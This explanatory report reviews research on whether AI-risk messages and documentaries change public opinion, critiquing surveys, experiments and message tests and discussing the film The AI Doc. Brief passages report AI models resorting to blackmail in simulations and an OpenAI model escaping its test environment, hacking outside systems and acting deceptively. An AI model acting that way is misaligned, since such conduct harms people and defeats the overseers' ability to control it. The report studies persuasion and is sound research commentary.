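Estimates rose most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about AI risk, by 12 points on average. They rose by 10 points among those with moderate knowledge and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal, and fell by 4 among the ten self-described experts. These averages are less precise than they look, because participants chose between seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. The 12-point rise reflects nine of the 15 newcomers moving up, typically by one range, and the fall among experts comes from two people.

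People who had heard a great deal about AI risk did not arrive with higher estimates than the newcomers. If the argument works best on people who haven't heard it, and raises their estimates permanently, those who had already heard it should have arrived with higher ones. The effect may wear off, or people who know little about AI risk may come to a lecture with that title only if they are already worried. A survey on a single evening can't distinguish between these explanations.

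The audience's median estimate was already 50% before the talk, compared with the researchers' 5%, and it rose to 70% afterwards. Some of this gap comes from wording, since the Harvard respondents had to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference. Some may come from AI progress since 2023. But Georgiadis's participants, who had not chosen to attend a talk about extinction, started at an average of 13.5%, much closer to the researchers.

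### Asking people whether they changed their minds

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson had 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family who helped to try out the survey, each read one of four short texts about AI risk. Participants answered questions only after reading, when they said whether the text had changed their concern about catastrophic risks and their views on federal regulation. The session took three minutes on average. Of the participants, 79% said they were more concerned and 81% said they were more supportive of regulation. Wilson calls public opinion on AI risk "highly tractable".

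The answer options account for much of the 79%. Participants could answer "less concerned", "no change", "slightly more concerned", "moderately more concerned" or "much more concerned". The three "more concerned" options counted as successes, so random answers would produce 60%. Wilson also scored the answers from −1 to 3. Random answers would average 1.0, and the participants averaged 1.5.

Balanced answer options would help, but the main problem is that people must recall how concerned they were before reading, compare that with how concerned they are now, and judge how much of the change the text caused. Most will instead answer an easier question, such as whether they found the text alarming. Someone who already feared an AI catastrophe may tick "much more concerned" to show agreement, even if their view hasn't changed. Someone who is unmoved may try to be helpful by ticking "slightly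 more concerned", the answer 27% chose. At Harvard, where people answered before and after an hour with a persuasive speaker, only 33% gave a higher answer the second time.

Wilson also reports an effect size of 0.228 (Cohen's f, which measures how far apart several groups' averages are) and interprets it as a moderate effect on concern. But it measures only how much the four texts differed from one another, and that difference was not statistically significant. A story about humans gradually losing control scored highest, at 1.88, compared with 1.24 to 1.52 for the other texts. With 25 readers per text, this result is only a reason to test such a story properly. Wilson paid $125.71 to recruit the 80 strangers, so a producer could cheaply use the same method to find out whether a script confuses people.

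### Experiments with a comparison group

Randomly assigning people to several groups helps only if researchers compare the groups. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave each of 900 Americans with no training in computer science one of five reading packets of seven or eight pages. They kept the 815 people who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading.

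Their main subject was anthropomorphic wording, which describes machines as if they were people. Four of the packets explained either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that chooses what a shop or streaming service shows its customers. Each explanation came in two versions, one with anthropomorphic wording and one without. In the first, nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the second, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

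The wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. For people's views of AI's overall impact on society, the data were eight times more probable if the wording had no effect than if it had one. The evidence favoured "no effect" on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. Cutting "the AI wants" from a script may make it more accurate, but probably won't change viewers' opinions in one sitting. With about 360 people per version, the experiment could still have missed effects as small as those of campaign advertisements. It also didn't measure the effects of hearing such language for years.

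The fifth packet covered the dangers of AI. Its 97 readers saw extracts from a paper on catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Afterwards they took a less positive view of AI's impact on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, because they included the packet just to check that a single reading could shift opinion. But the study assigned readers to all five packets at random, so the published averages allow a rough comparison with the other four groups. Each figure in the table is a change on a five-point scale.

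| Outcome | Danger texts | Other four groups (average) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on society is positive | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Safety testing of AI is effective | −0.32 | +0.18 | −0.50 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.55 | +0.41 |

On the first two outcomes, the danger texts had a larger effect than the before-and-after change suggests, because opinion in the other groups moved slightly the opposite way. On the third, worry about losing control of AI, the danger group became more worried relative to the other groups. It seems to have become a little less worried than it was at the start, a result Hou and colleagues class as inconclusive, but that comparison is misleading because the researchers avoided repeating questions. People first rated fairly mild statements (for example, that humans may come to rely too much on AI) and later stronger ones (for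 example, that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off). Agreement fell in every group because the later statements were harder to accept.

This comparison has its own weaknesses. The other groups read about ordinary technology, and agreement fell furthest among those who read about recommendation systems. Against the language-model groups alone, the difference on loss of control is about 0.2. The comprehension test removed 3 of the 100 people who read the danger texts, but 82 of the 800 others. The first row is the most reliable because its question, about society, was identical both times.

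An Oxford master's dissertation, *Is Fear Productive When Communicating AI X-risk?*, has a better design for testing messages about extinction. Its experiment randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that AI is advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One dealt only with the dangers, another stressed promising ways to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

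The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not significant. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. The articles had small effects on people's intention to read or talk more about the subject.

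With roughly 300 people in each group, the experiment could detect differences of about d = 0.23, so it could easily have missed a modest difference between the hopeful and the frightening article. The student warns that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The student also attributes much of the effect to fear, but this explanation is less certain than the effect itself because the experiment randomly assigned the articles, not the feelings people reported afterwards. One commenter pointed out that each tone had only one article, so the articles could have differed in some other way that mattered.

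Two experiments in *Science Communication* show that persuasion depends heavily on the strength of the material. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested very weak material on an excellent sample of 1,936 adults from a nationally representative panel. In March 2020, each person read a definition of AI followed by one sentence about its promise, one sentence warning that it could end humanity, both, or neither. On a scale from 0 to 4, average support for AI was 2.50 with no extra sentence, 2.59 after the hopeful one and 2.41 after the warning. Neither the hopeful group nor the warning group differed reliably from the control group, but they differed from each other by 0.17 standard deviations.

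The researchers also showed some people pictures of Amazon's Alexa device and the Siri logo, of friendly household robots, or of the murderous machines in the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. The pictures had no reliable effect by themselves. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Alexa and Siri with the hopeful sentence. These are the extremes of 16 small groups, so chance probably exaggerates the gap. These results give little reason to think that a menacing robot on a video's thumbnail persuades anyone, though it may still attract clicks, which the experiment didn't measure.

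In the later experiment, which Hou and colleagues cite as evidence that warnings can change views of AI, researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024. Some read a full mock news story of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI for matters such as jobs, health care and education. Compared with the control group, the story about risks lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, while the story about benefits raised it by 0.24. The story about risks also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points. It made readers more inclined to think that science creates new problems instead of solving old ones, which an advocacy group may not want.

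The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on the story. The control group had no story, so it lost no one this way. This left 877 people in the risk group, 829 in the benefit group and 1,330 in the control group, and the uneven drop-out may have made the groups less comparable. The published text also gives identical figures for support for AI and for whether its benefits outweigh its risks, which may be a copying error. The effect is probably real, given its size, but these problems make the exact number unreliable.

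Experts may be harder to persuade than the public, but there is little evidence. Field randomly assigned AI experts one of four readings. Three were warnings: an extract by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook; an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy; and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic account of the near future. The control was a *Wired* article about preventing misuse of AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by a statistically significant amount. Field suggests that experts hold coherent worldviews that a short reading doesn't change.

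That may be true, but the survey would have given the same result even if the readings had been fairly persuasive. Only 87 people got past the reading to the last part of the survey, about 22 per group. Even when people are also questioned beforehand, a survey with groups that small can reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.6 or more, and few persuasive texts have effects that large. The experts' written comments may be more useful to a producer. Several objected to readings that extrapolated from a graph, and one complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization". Russell's extract, the most sober of the three warnings, got the best plausibility ratings.

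Other projects test messages instead of finished articles or films. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 people between 2022 and 2024. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports how focus groups reacted to messages on AI risk this summer. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. Hoes and Gilardi found that such messages do not distract people from AI's present harms, according to the University of Zurich. These results can help a producer choose a theme, but they don't show whether a particular film works.

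### The missing test

No large randomised test that showed people a real AI-risk video and followed up weeks later appears to have been published in 2026. One such video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* from the channel AI in Context, has passed 10 million views, according to 80,000 Hours' *New Video*. Its producers track how long people watch, but they call the value of an hour of viewing "genuinely uncertain" in 80,000 Hours' *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*.

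Researchers have run this kind of test on other subjects. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* describes an experiment in which some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for an immigration policy, while others discussed the policy with a chatbot. The researchers asked participants for their opinions immediately afterwards and again five weeks later. A similar experiment could use an AI-risk video instead of the teacher's and show a control group an unrelated video.

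The control group matters even more in a test that lasts for weeks, because news has time to change opinion. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share of people who named AI as a possible cause of extinction before seeing any material rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023, while ChatGPT was constantly in the news. (The Observatory calls this growth of 178%, but it is 78%.) The first figure includes Dutch participants and the second doesn't, which may explain part of the rise. Even so, a producer who surveyed viewers in December and April without a control group would have credited the video with any change caused by news about ChatGPT.

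Such a test is affordable. With a good pre-measure, 800 people per group is enough to detect d = 0.1. If 30% of participants fail to return for the second survey, the researchers need to start with about 1,150 per group, or 2,300 in all. Hou and colleagues paid $16.50 for a session that averaged 38 minutes, long enough for a half-hour video and a short questionnaire. At that rate, the first session would cost about $38,000, plus the recruitment site's fees and a smaller payment for the follow-up.

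## Choosing which risk to lead with

A producer who can't wait for such a test still has to decide how the film begins. It can open with the claim that AI could kill everyone, or it can open with something viewers already worry about, such as their jobs, children or privacy, and bring up extinction later or not at all.

The argument for opening with extinction is that it is what the funder fears and the main reason to want a halt to the most advanced research. A viewer who has heard only about layoffs has little reason to support a halt. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an online essay by a technology founder, ControlAI's three-person team also used this approach to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly.

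The founder nevertheless recommends the opposite for the general public. London's largest protest devoted to AI risk drew about 300 people in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Signing is much easier than marching, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in support. But more than 800 community groups in 49 US states now oppose data centres, mostly because of water, electricity bills and noise. Jobs and family also matter to people who never think about AI policy. In the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey of five countries, 57% worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

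### What a ranking can show

The most direct evidence for opening with everyday harms is a message test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They tested the messages with best-worst ranking, also known as MaxDiff. Each of 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the respondent chose the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition.

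People who rate messages one at a time tend to give them all high marks. MaxDiff forces them to choose. The simplest way to score a message is

(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Each respondent saw 60 messages, counting repeats, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,500 times. A message that people chose as most compelling 1,225 times and as least compelling 525 times would score (1,225 − 525) ÷ 3,500 = 0.2. If everyone chose at random, every message would score about zero.

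Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last overall. The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, whom many YouTube producers want to reach. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so Americans don't dismiss every kind of catastrophe.

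These scores measure relative stated preference and can't show whether anyone changed their mind. Each question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme has to finish last even if all six persuade people. Suppose a randomised experiment found that four messages raised support for an AI law by 7, 6, 5 and 4 points. Respondents who ranked them accurately would put the 4-point message last, and they would produce the same ranking if the messages had changed support by 0, −1, −2 and −3 points.

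Travis M.'s *Study Report*, published by the website Clearer Thinking, describes a survey from the same month in which 403 Americans separately rated 16 concerns about AI from 0 to 4. Every concern except the suffering of AI systems averaged above 2, "somewhat concerned", including superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Jobs came fourth, behind misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Authoritarian control included mass surveillance, so it was the closest item to privacy, which was not among the Seismic themes.

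Each theme had three messages, so its rank depends partly on which sentences the researchers happened to write. One mental-health message, about an AI therapist that left its user doubting what was real, pulled down the average for its whole theme. A single sentence also leaves no room to explain an unfamiliar argument, while a film may have an hour.

A British experiment came closer to measuring action. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had 3,467 adults read about harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that environmental harm topped the Lab's index at 100, followed by jobs at 58, damage to relationships at 38 and extinction at 14. The top score is exactly 100, so the researchers probably rescaled the index. The 14 is therefore not a percentage of readers, and it doesn't show how much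 the extinction text achieved. But the design was stronger than a ranking. In its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Lab planned to split participants between different harms and count real actions such as signing a petition, which over a quarter of participants did.

Extinction ranked last under two quite different methods in two countries, which is fairly good evidence that it makes a weak opening for a general audience. The evidence for jobs is more mixed. In the Seismic focus groups, people cared about losing work but rarely connected it to politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

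### Why extinction does badly

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result with three ideas from psychology. They concede that applying these ideas to AI is "inferential", and they conclude more than the research they cite supports.

Trippenbach and colleagues draw on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death defend their self-esteem and their view of the world, and push the reminder away. The studies they cite concern reactions to people who break or uphold cultural values, cancer patients' conversations about dying, and consumers' views of brands. None tested warnings about AI. The paper's best example also fits the theory badly, because it shows the public seeking out stories about death. After news reports about suicides linked to chatbots, Google searches for "AI suicide" far outnumbered searches for "AI extinction".

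Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling, is well documented, even among highly educated people. It could explain why viewers doubt a forecast of rapid AI progress, but not why the many people who accept the danger still rank it below jobs.

The self-reference effect is the finding that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues extend it from memory to political action, arguing that AI takeover is too remote from people's lives to move them. But their respondents don't seem to be thinking only of themselves. People aged 65 and over, most of whom no longer work, responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, and people without children ranked the children's theme second. In Travis M.'s survey, 43% were more concerned about AI's effect on society than on their own lives, and only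 2.4% were more concerned for themselves.

People who rejected the 2023 statement on extinction gave Rethink Priorities a simpler explanation, which was that other threats seemed more imminent or extinction seemed implausible. The difference matters for a film because a concrete example might help if viewers find extinction remote or implausible, but better evidence won't help if they are avoiding the thought of death.

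### Famous names and a real incident

The research firm Engagious tested both a famous name and a concrete example in July and August 2026. It used dial tests, in which participants listen to a script and turn a dial or move a slider to show how they feel about it from moment to moment, then take part in a discussion. Engagious held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

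In July the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked outside systems and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

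Polls show a similar political divide. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Even so, in Public First's September poll, 61% of Americans who had voted for the right in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 72% of those who had voted for the left, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

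Dial tests are good for finding the sentence at which an audience stops believing a script, but their results don't generalise to a population. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part, and such groups are usually small. With 40 participants, the margin of error for a percentage near 50 would be about ±15 points. Engagious also recruited by ideology, which leaves out people in the middle, and participants in a discussion influence one another. *UK Compass* (2026), a report on British opinion, gives a more representative picture by combining focus groups and real-time tests of five policy messages with a survey of 2,774 adults.

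The two rounds differed in other ways besides the incident. The August script admitted that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't believe of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped. It is also unclear how much messengers matter. In an online experiment by the economist Abel Brodeur and co-authors on AI's energy use, it made very little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. Company heads may be a special case, since conservatives could suspect them of promoting their own products.

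Engagious recommends a fixed order: present problems such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then the incident, then future catastrophe, then specific laws. It reports no test of a script that opened with extinction, so its groups are much stronger evidence for using the incident than for the order. Its July groups supported all six policies in the script, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A funder whose only goal is support for those policies may not need to mention extinction.

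### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Some critics object on moral grounds to opening with extinction. They argue that talk of a speculative catastrophe takes attention from people AI is already harming, through biased decisions, deepfakes or lost work, and that it suits AI companies. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

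Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the manner of the *New York Times*. The table gives the difference between the group that read about existential risks and the control group. An asterisk marks results that were still statistically significant after correcting for the 69 hypotheses tested, and a dash means the researchers did not ask the question in that form.

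| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made readers think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, the figures in the other three rows would be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). In Study 3, which had 4,800 participants, the same question showed a small change in the opposite direction. Participants in every group still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

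This is strong evidence that hearing about extinction doesn't stop people from caring about bias or jobs. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post from the side that fears extinction, treats the result as a general rule. Travis M.'s survey supports that rule, since people who worried more about one danger tended to worry more about all the others.

But people in an experiment can rate every risk as more worrying at once, while newspapers, regulators and charities have limited space, staff and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show whether extinction talk affects funding and regulatory attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also finds the evidence for such an effect weak. Investment in AI and fear of AI grew together, but ChatGPT may have caused both. The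 same paper accepts that some framing could distract if it is abstract, concerns only systems that don't yet exist and plays down current harms, all of which a producer can avoid.

Experts don't divide neatly between present harms and extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three risks that worried them most over the next five years from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%. Either would be a reasonable opening for a film that starts with something already happening and goes on to cover catastrophe.

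### Is it honest to open with jobs?

Suppose a funder who mainly fears extinction pays for a film that opens with a laid-off illustrator. Defenders of this choice point out that the illustrator's problem is real and that good teachers start with what their audience knows. They also argue that the remedies overlap. Trippenbach and colleagues list safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, which could reduce harm to a teenager using a chatbot and also help prevent a catastrophe. On this view, the same law can give both viewers and the funder something they want.

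The opposite answer is that viewers are supporting a cause they haven't heard about. One reader who commented on *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* thinks the arguments for extinction are wrong, and would join a movement about AI's visible harms but not one solely about extinction. A film about jobs could recruit this person, who might reasonably feel tricked on learning what the campaign was for. The remedies also overlap only partly. A ban on superintelligence would do little for the illustrator, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign about present harms might end in age limits for chatbots, which do little about extinction.

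They recommend vivid stories of present harm partly because of the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They accept that a story about a suicide linked to a chatbot may make such deaths seem more common than they are, but call these stories relevant "regardless of how common they may be". A film that uses a rare case without saying how rare it is leaves viewers with a false belief about its frequency, whatever the funder's motives.

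Opening with jobs therefore seems fair when the film treats jobs as a subject in its own right, with accurate numbers and a remedy that would help workers, and when its makers don't hide their larger concern. It's hard to defend when the illustrator is there only to get viewers to sign something else. The London march in February combined the two concerns more openly. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, organised it with Pull the Plug, which campaigns on existing harms, and the two groups were present in equal numbers, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. A producer who is unsure about a film can show it to a test audience, explain afterwards what the funder fears most, and ask whether anyone feels misled.

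## What documentaries change, and for how long

Nobody appears to have published a survey or an experiment on viewers of *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, the best-known documentary about AI risk. The public information about it consists of ticket sales, reviews and the plans of groups campaigning around it. The most useful indirect evidence of what it may have changed comes from three experiments on a film about eating meat. That film had a large effect on what viewers said they would do, but no detectable effect on what they reported eating two weeks later.

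### *The AI Doc* and its audience

Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, who directed *The AI Doc*, were both expecting children, and Roher asks many of his interviewees whether this is a good or a bad time to have a child. One answers that there has never been a better time in human history, according to Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky won't have a child under present conditions, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, tells people to do what they would have done anyway, according to thezvi's *Movie Review*. Sam Altman says he isn't scared and is expecting a baby in March. That line drew something between a laugh and a gasp at the Sundance premiere in January 2026, according to Silverstein's *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (2026).

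Roher hears from people who expect extinction, looks for optimists to calm him down, listens to critics of AI's present harms and interviews the heads of the leading AI companies. He ends by urging viewers to help shape what happens, without defending a forecast. The cast is unusually broad for a film on this subject and includes Yudkowsky, the technology investor Reid Hoffman, and Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry.

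thezvi reports that the film was praised by people who otherwise strongly disagree, including Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and "Beff Jezos", the online name of a leader of the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Each side reportedly got what it most wanted from the film. That makes the film harder to evaluate. If it frightens one viewer and reassures another, average concern may not change even though both have changed their minds, so a study should count how many viewers moved in each direction.

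A panel of professors who discussed the film after a screening at Dartmouth in May was less impressed, agreeing that it amplifies the hype and anxiety that bring AI companies investment and contracts. *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* considered the film's best quality to be that it tries to start a conversation more than to reach conclusions. Coak, in *Are you an apocalyptist or an optimist*, learned a great deal from it but came out exactly as anxious as before. One reviewer can't show how audiences in general respond, but a survey that asked only about worry would find that the film had no effect on her.

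Two other AI documentaries reached audiences in 2026. *Ghost in the Machine* traces links between Silicon Valley's founders and eugenics. In *Deepfaking Sam Altman*, the director fails to get an interview with Altman and builds a chatbot to imitate him. Neither is mainly about extinction, and no one seems to have studied their audiences.

*The AI Doc* opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March and took $646,020 in its first weekend, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026). Takings fell 61% the following weekend, and the total after two weeks was $1,271,825. At an assumed $12 a ticket, that is about 106,000 admissions, with each cinema selling about 23 tickets a day on the opening weekend. The film reached the streaming service Peacock in May and Netflix on 15 September. The Center for Humane Technology, whose founders appear in the film, then announced in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix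 + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it conveniently. That figure refers to access, and neither service seems to have published the number who watched.

Streaming probably changed who watched the film as well as how many did. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* describes it as made for people who occasionally use a chatbot and don't know why it is controversial. Such people rarely buy a cinema ticket for a documentary about AI. But Upworthy's *'The AI Doc' documentary on Netflix is horrifying, hopeful, and beautifully human* is by someone who normally skips technology documentaries, came across this one while scrolling one night and watched to the end.

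National polls can't fill the gap. A poll of 1,000 American adults in April would have included, on average, fewer than 0.5 people who had seen the film in a cinema. If streaming has since brought the film to 5 million American adults, nearly 2% of the total, and the film raised their support for an AI law by 8 points, national support would rise by 0.15 points. An ordinary poll can't detect a change that small.

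The timing of the Netflix release makes its effect on public concern even harder to isolate. Antena 3's *Un documentar nou pe Netflix arată „care-i faza” cu AI-ul* (2026) notes that in the same weeks Amodei and Altman called for more caution about the pace of development, reports appeared of AI models escaping their test environments, and the United Nations warned of an existential risk. Any rise in public concern that autumn could have come from those events rather than the film.

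### What a show of hands is worth

Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc* came with a campaign that offers viewers a discussion guide, a report called the AI Roadmap and membership of the Human Movement. The roadmap's seven principles include safety testing before release, legal liability for AI companies and limits agreed between countries. The Center also asks people to share the film with five others and to host a screening. Guide downloads, sign-ups and screenings are better evidence than opinions because they are things people do, but the Center gives no totals for any of them.

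Most producers will be tempted to collect evidence at screenings. Piedmont, California, held one with a panel discussion in late September. Piedmont Exedra's *AI doc screening, community talk moderated by Bloomberg's Emily Chang* advertised tickets for a $50 donation, with proceeds going to a local booster group. At a hypothetical screening of this kind with 200 people, the moderator might ask who thinks AI needs stronger laws and see 150 hands go up.

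That figure is very weak evidence of the film's effect. People willing to give $50 for an evening about AI probably cared about the subject already, and if 140 of them would have raised a hand on the way in, the film won over ten people at most. Some will have waited to see what their neighbours did. The high-school students, whom the organisers had encouraged to come, may have been influenced by parents sitting beside them. Anyone who hated the film may have gone home before the question.

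Even a careful questionnaire at the exit would, like the show of hands, record what people say while the film is still fresh. The research on meat shows how misleading that can be.

### Three tests of one film about meat

*Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) tested *Good For Us*, a 20-minute film by the animal-welfare charity The Humane League. The film promotes plant-based eating on grounds of health, the environment and animal suffering, and includes graphic footage from farms and slaughterhouses. The researchers registered their methods in advance and randomly assigned participants to watch either the film or a talk of the same length about shame.

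In the first experiment, participants watched one of the two videos. Twelve days later, the researchers invited them to take what looked like an unrelated survey about food. It asked how much they had eaten of 15 kinds of food, including two decoys, in the past week. Only 3% of those who had seen the film gave answers suggesting that they knew the study's purpose, compared with 1% of the control group.

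The two groups had eaten almost the same amount of meat, eggs and dairy. Earlier studies had mostly found that such material works, so the researchers ran a second experiment using the usual method. They showed the same videos to similar people and asked them immediately afterwards how their eating was likely to change over the next week. This time, 68% of those who had seen the film said they would cut down, compared with 20% of the control group.

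They designed the third experiment to favor the film. They recruited from a Stanford University register of people interested in nutrition research, stopped the film twice to ask viewers what they had found compelling, and invited them to pledge to give up or reduce particular foods. The 60% of viewers who pledged chose a target date and a strategy, and received a personal email reminder a week later. After two weeks they reported eating 2.5 ounces less than the control group, slightly more than the weight of an egg, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the table, a positive effect size means less meat, eggs and dairy, and the brackets give the 95% confidence interval.

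| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 649 | 300 | 665 |
| When they answered | 12 days later | Immediately | 14 days later |
| What they reported | Past week's eating | Plans for next week | Past week's eating |
| Effect size (d) | 0.01 (−0.15 to 0.17) | 0.65 (0.41 to 0.88) | 0.09 (−0.14 to 0.32) |

These experiments make it very unlikely that the film caused a lasting change in eating anywhere near as large as the change in stated plans. They don't rule out a smaller effect. The first is consistent with an effect of up to about 0.17, more than three times that of the stronger campaign advertisements, and the third experiment is less precise because only one in three participants came back.

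In a secondary analysis of the first experiment, Mathur and colleagues estimate a barely significant drop of 8.8 ounces a week among people who had paid attention to the film. That figure is suspect. The main difference between the groups was a third of an ounce, and the share who passed the attention check was 67 percentage points higher in the film group. Dividing the first number by the second, as researchers do in encouragement designs, would give about half an ounce. Most of the 8.8 ounces must come from other choices in the calculation.

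The study is also more credible because Peacock's employer had good reason to want a better result. Peacock worked at The Humane League Labs, the research arm of the charity that made the film. In 2019 the charity's advertising brought 13 million visits to websites showing this and similar films.

### Where the effect goes

The 13 million visits in those advertising figures produced 8 million minutes of viewing, or about 37 seconds a visit. Participants in the experiments watched for 20 minutes because the researchers had asked them to. A film that could persuade people who watch all of it may therefore change very few minds online, where most visitors leave before the argument begins.

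People who do stay to the end are often those who least needed persuading. A committed vegetarian has already given up meat, and cinema audiences for *The AI Doc* probably already feared AI, as the Harvard audience did. The film could still help worried viewers by giving them facts or a group to join, but a producer should call that mobilisation and measure it by what viewers do.

Although 68% of viewers said they planned to eat less meat, no change was visible two weeks later. This gap has several possible causes, and the experiments can't fully separate them. Viewers may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. They may have meant it but given in when tempted. Or the film may have changed their views for only a few days.

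Mathur and colleagues checked for the first of these in their second experiment by also asking what people had eaten in the week before they saw the video. The film can't have changed those meals, so any difference between the groups beyond chance would have to come from flattery or wishful memory. The film group reported eating 4 ounces less, but the margin of error included zero. This is weak evidence of flattery, though the check may miss some of it, because people can shade an answer about next week more easily than one about last week.

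In the first experiment, the groups also gave similar answers at 12 days about how much they valued health, the environment and animal welfare. If viewers had kept their new convictions but failed to act on them, some difference would probably have remained in those answers. The result fits better with convictions that faded or were never very deep. But no one answered the same question both on the day and two weeks later, which is needed to measure fading.

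Follow-up surveys can also make an effect appear to last when it hasn't. In *Changing Hearts and Plates*, researchers gave 685 students either an animal-advocacy pamphlet or a control pamphlet and emailed them a survey about a month later. Only 49% completed it, and people who ate less meat were more likely to do so. Suppose 500 viewers of an AI film are worried about AI and 500 are not, both before the screening and a month later. If 60% of the worried viewers and 40% of the others answer the follow-up survey, 300 of the 500 respondents will be worried. The film will appear to have raised the share of worried viewers from 50% to 60%, even though it changed nobody's view.

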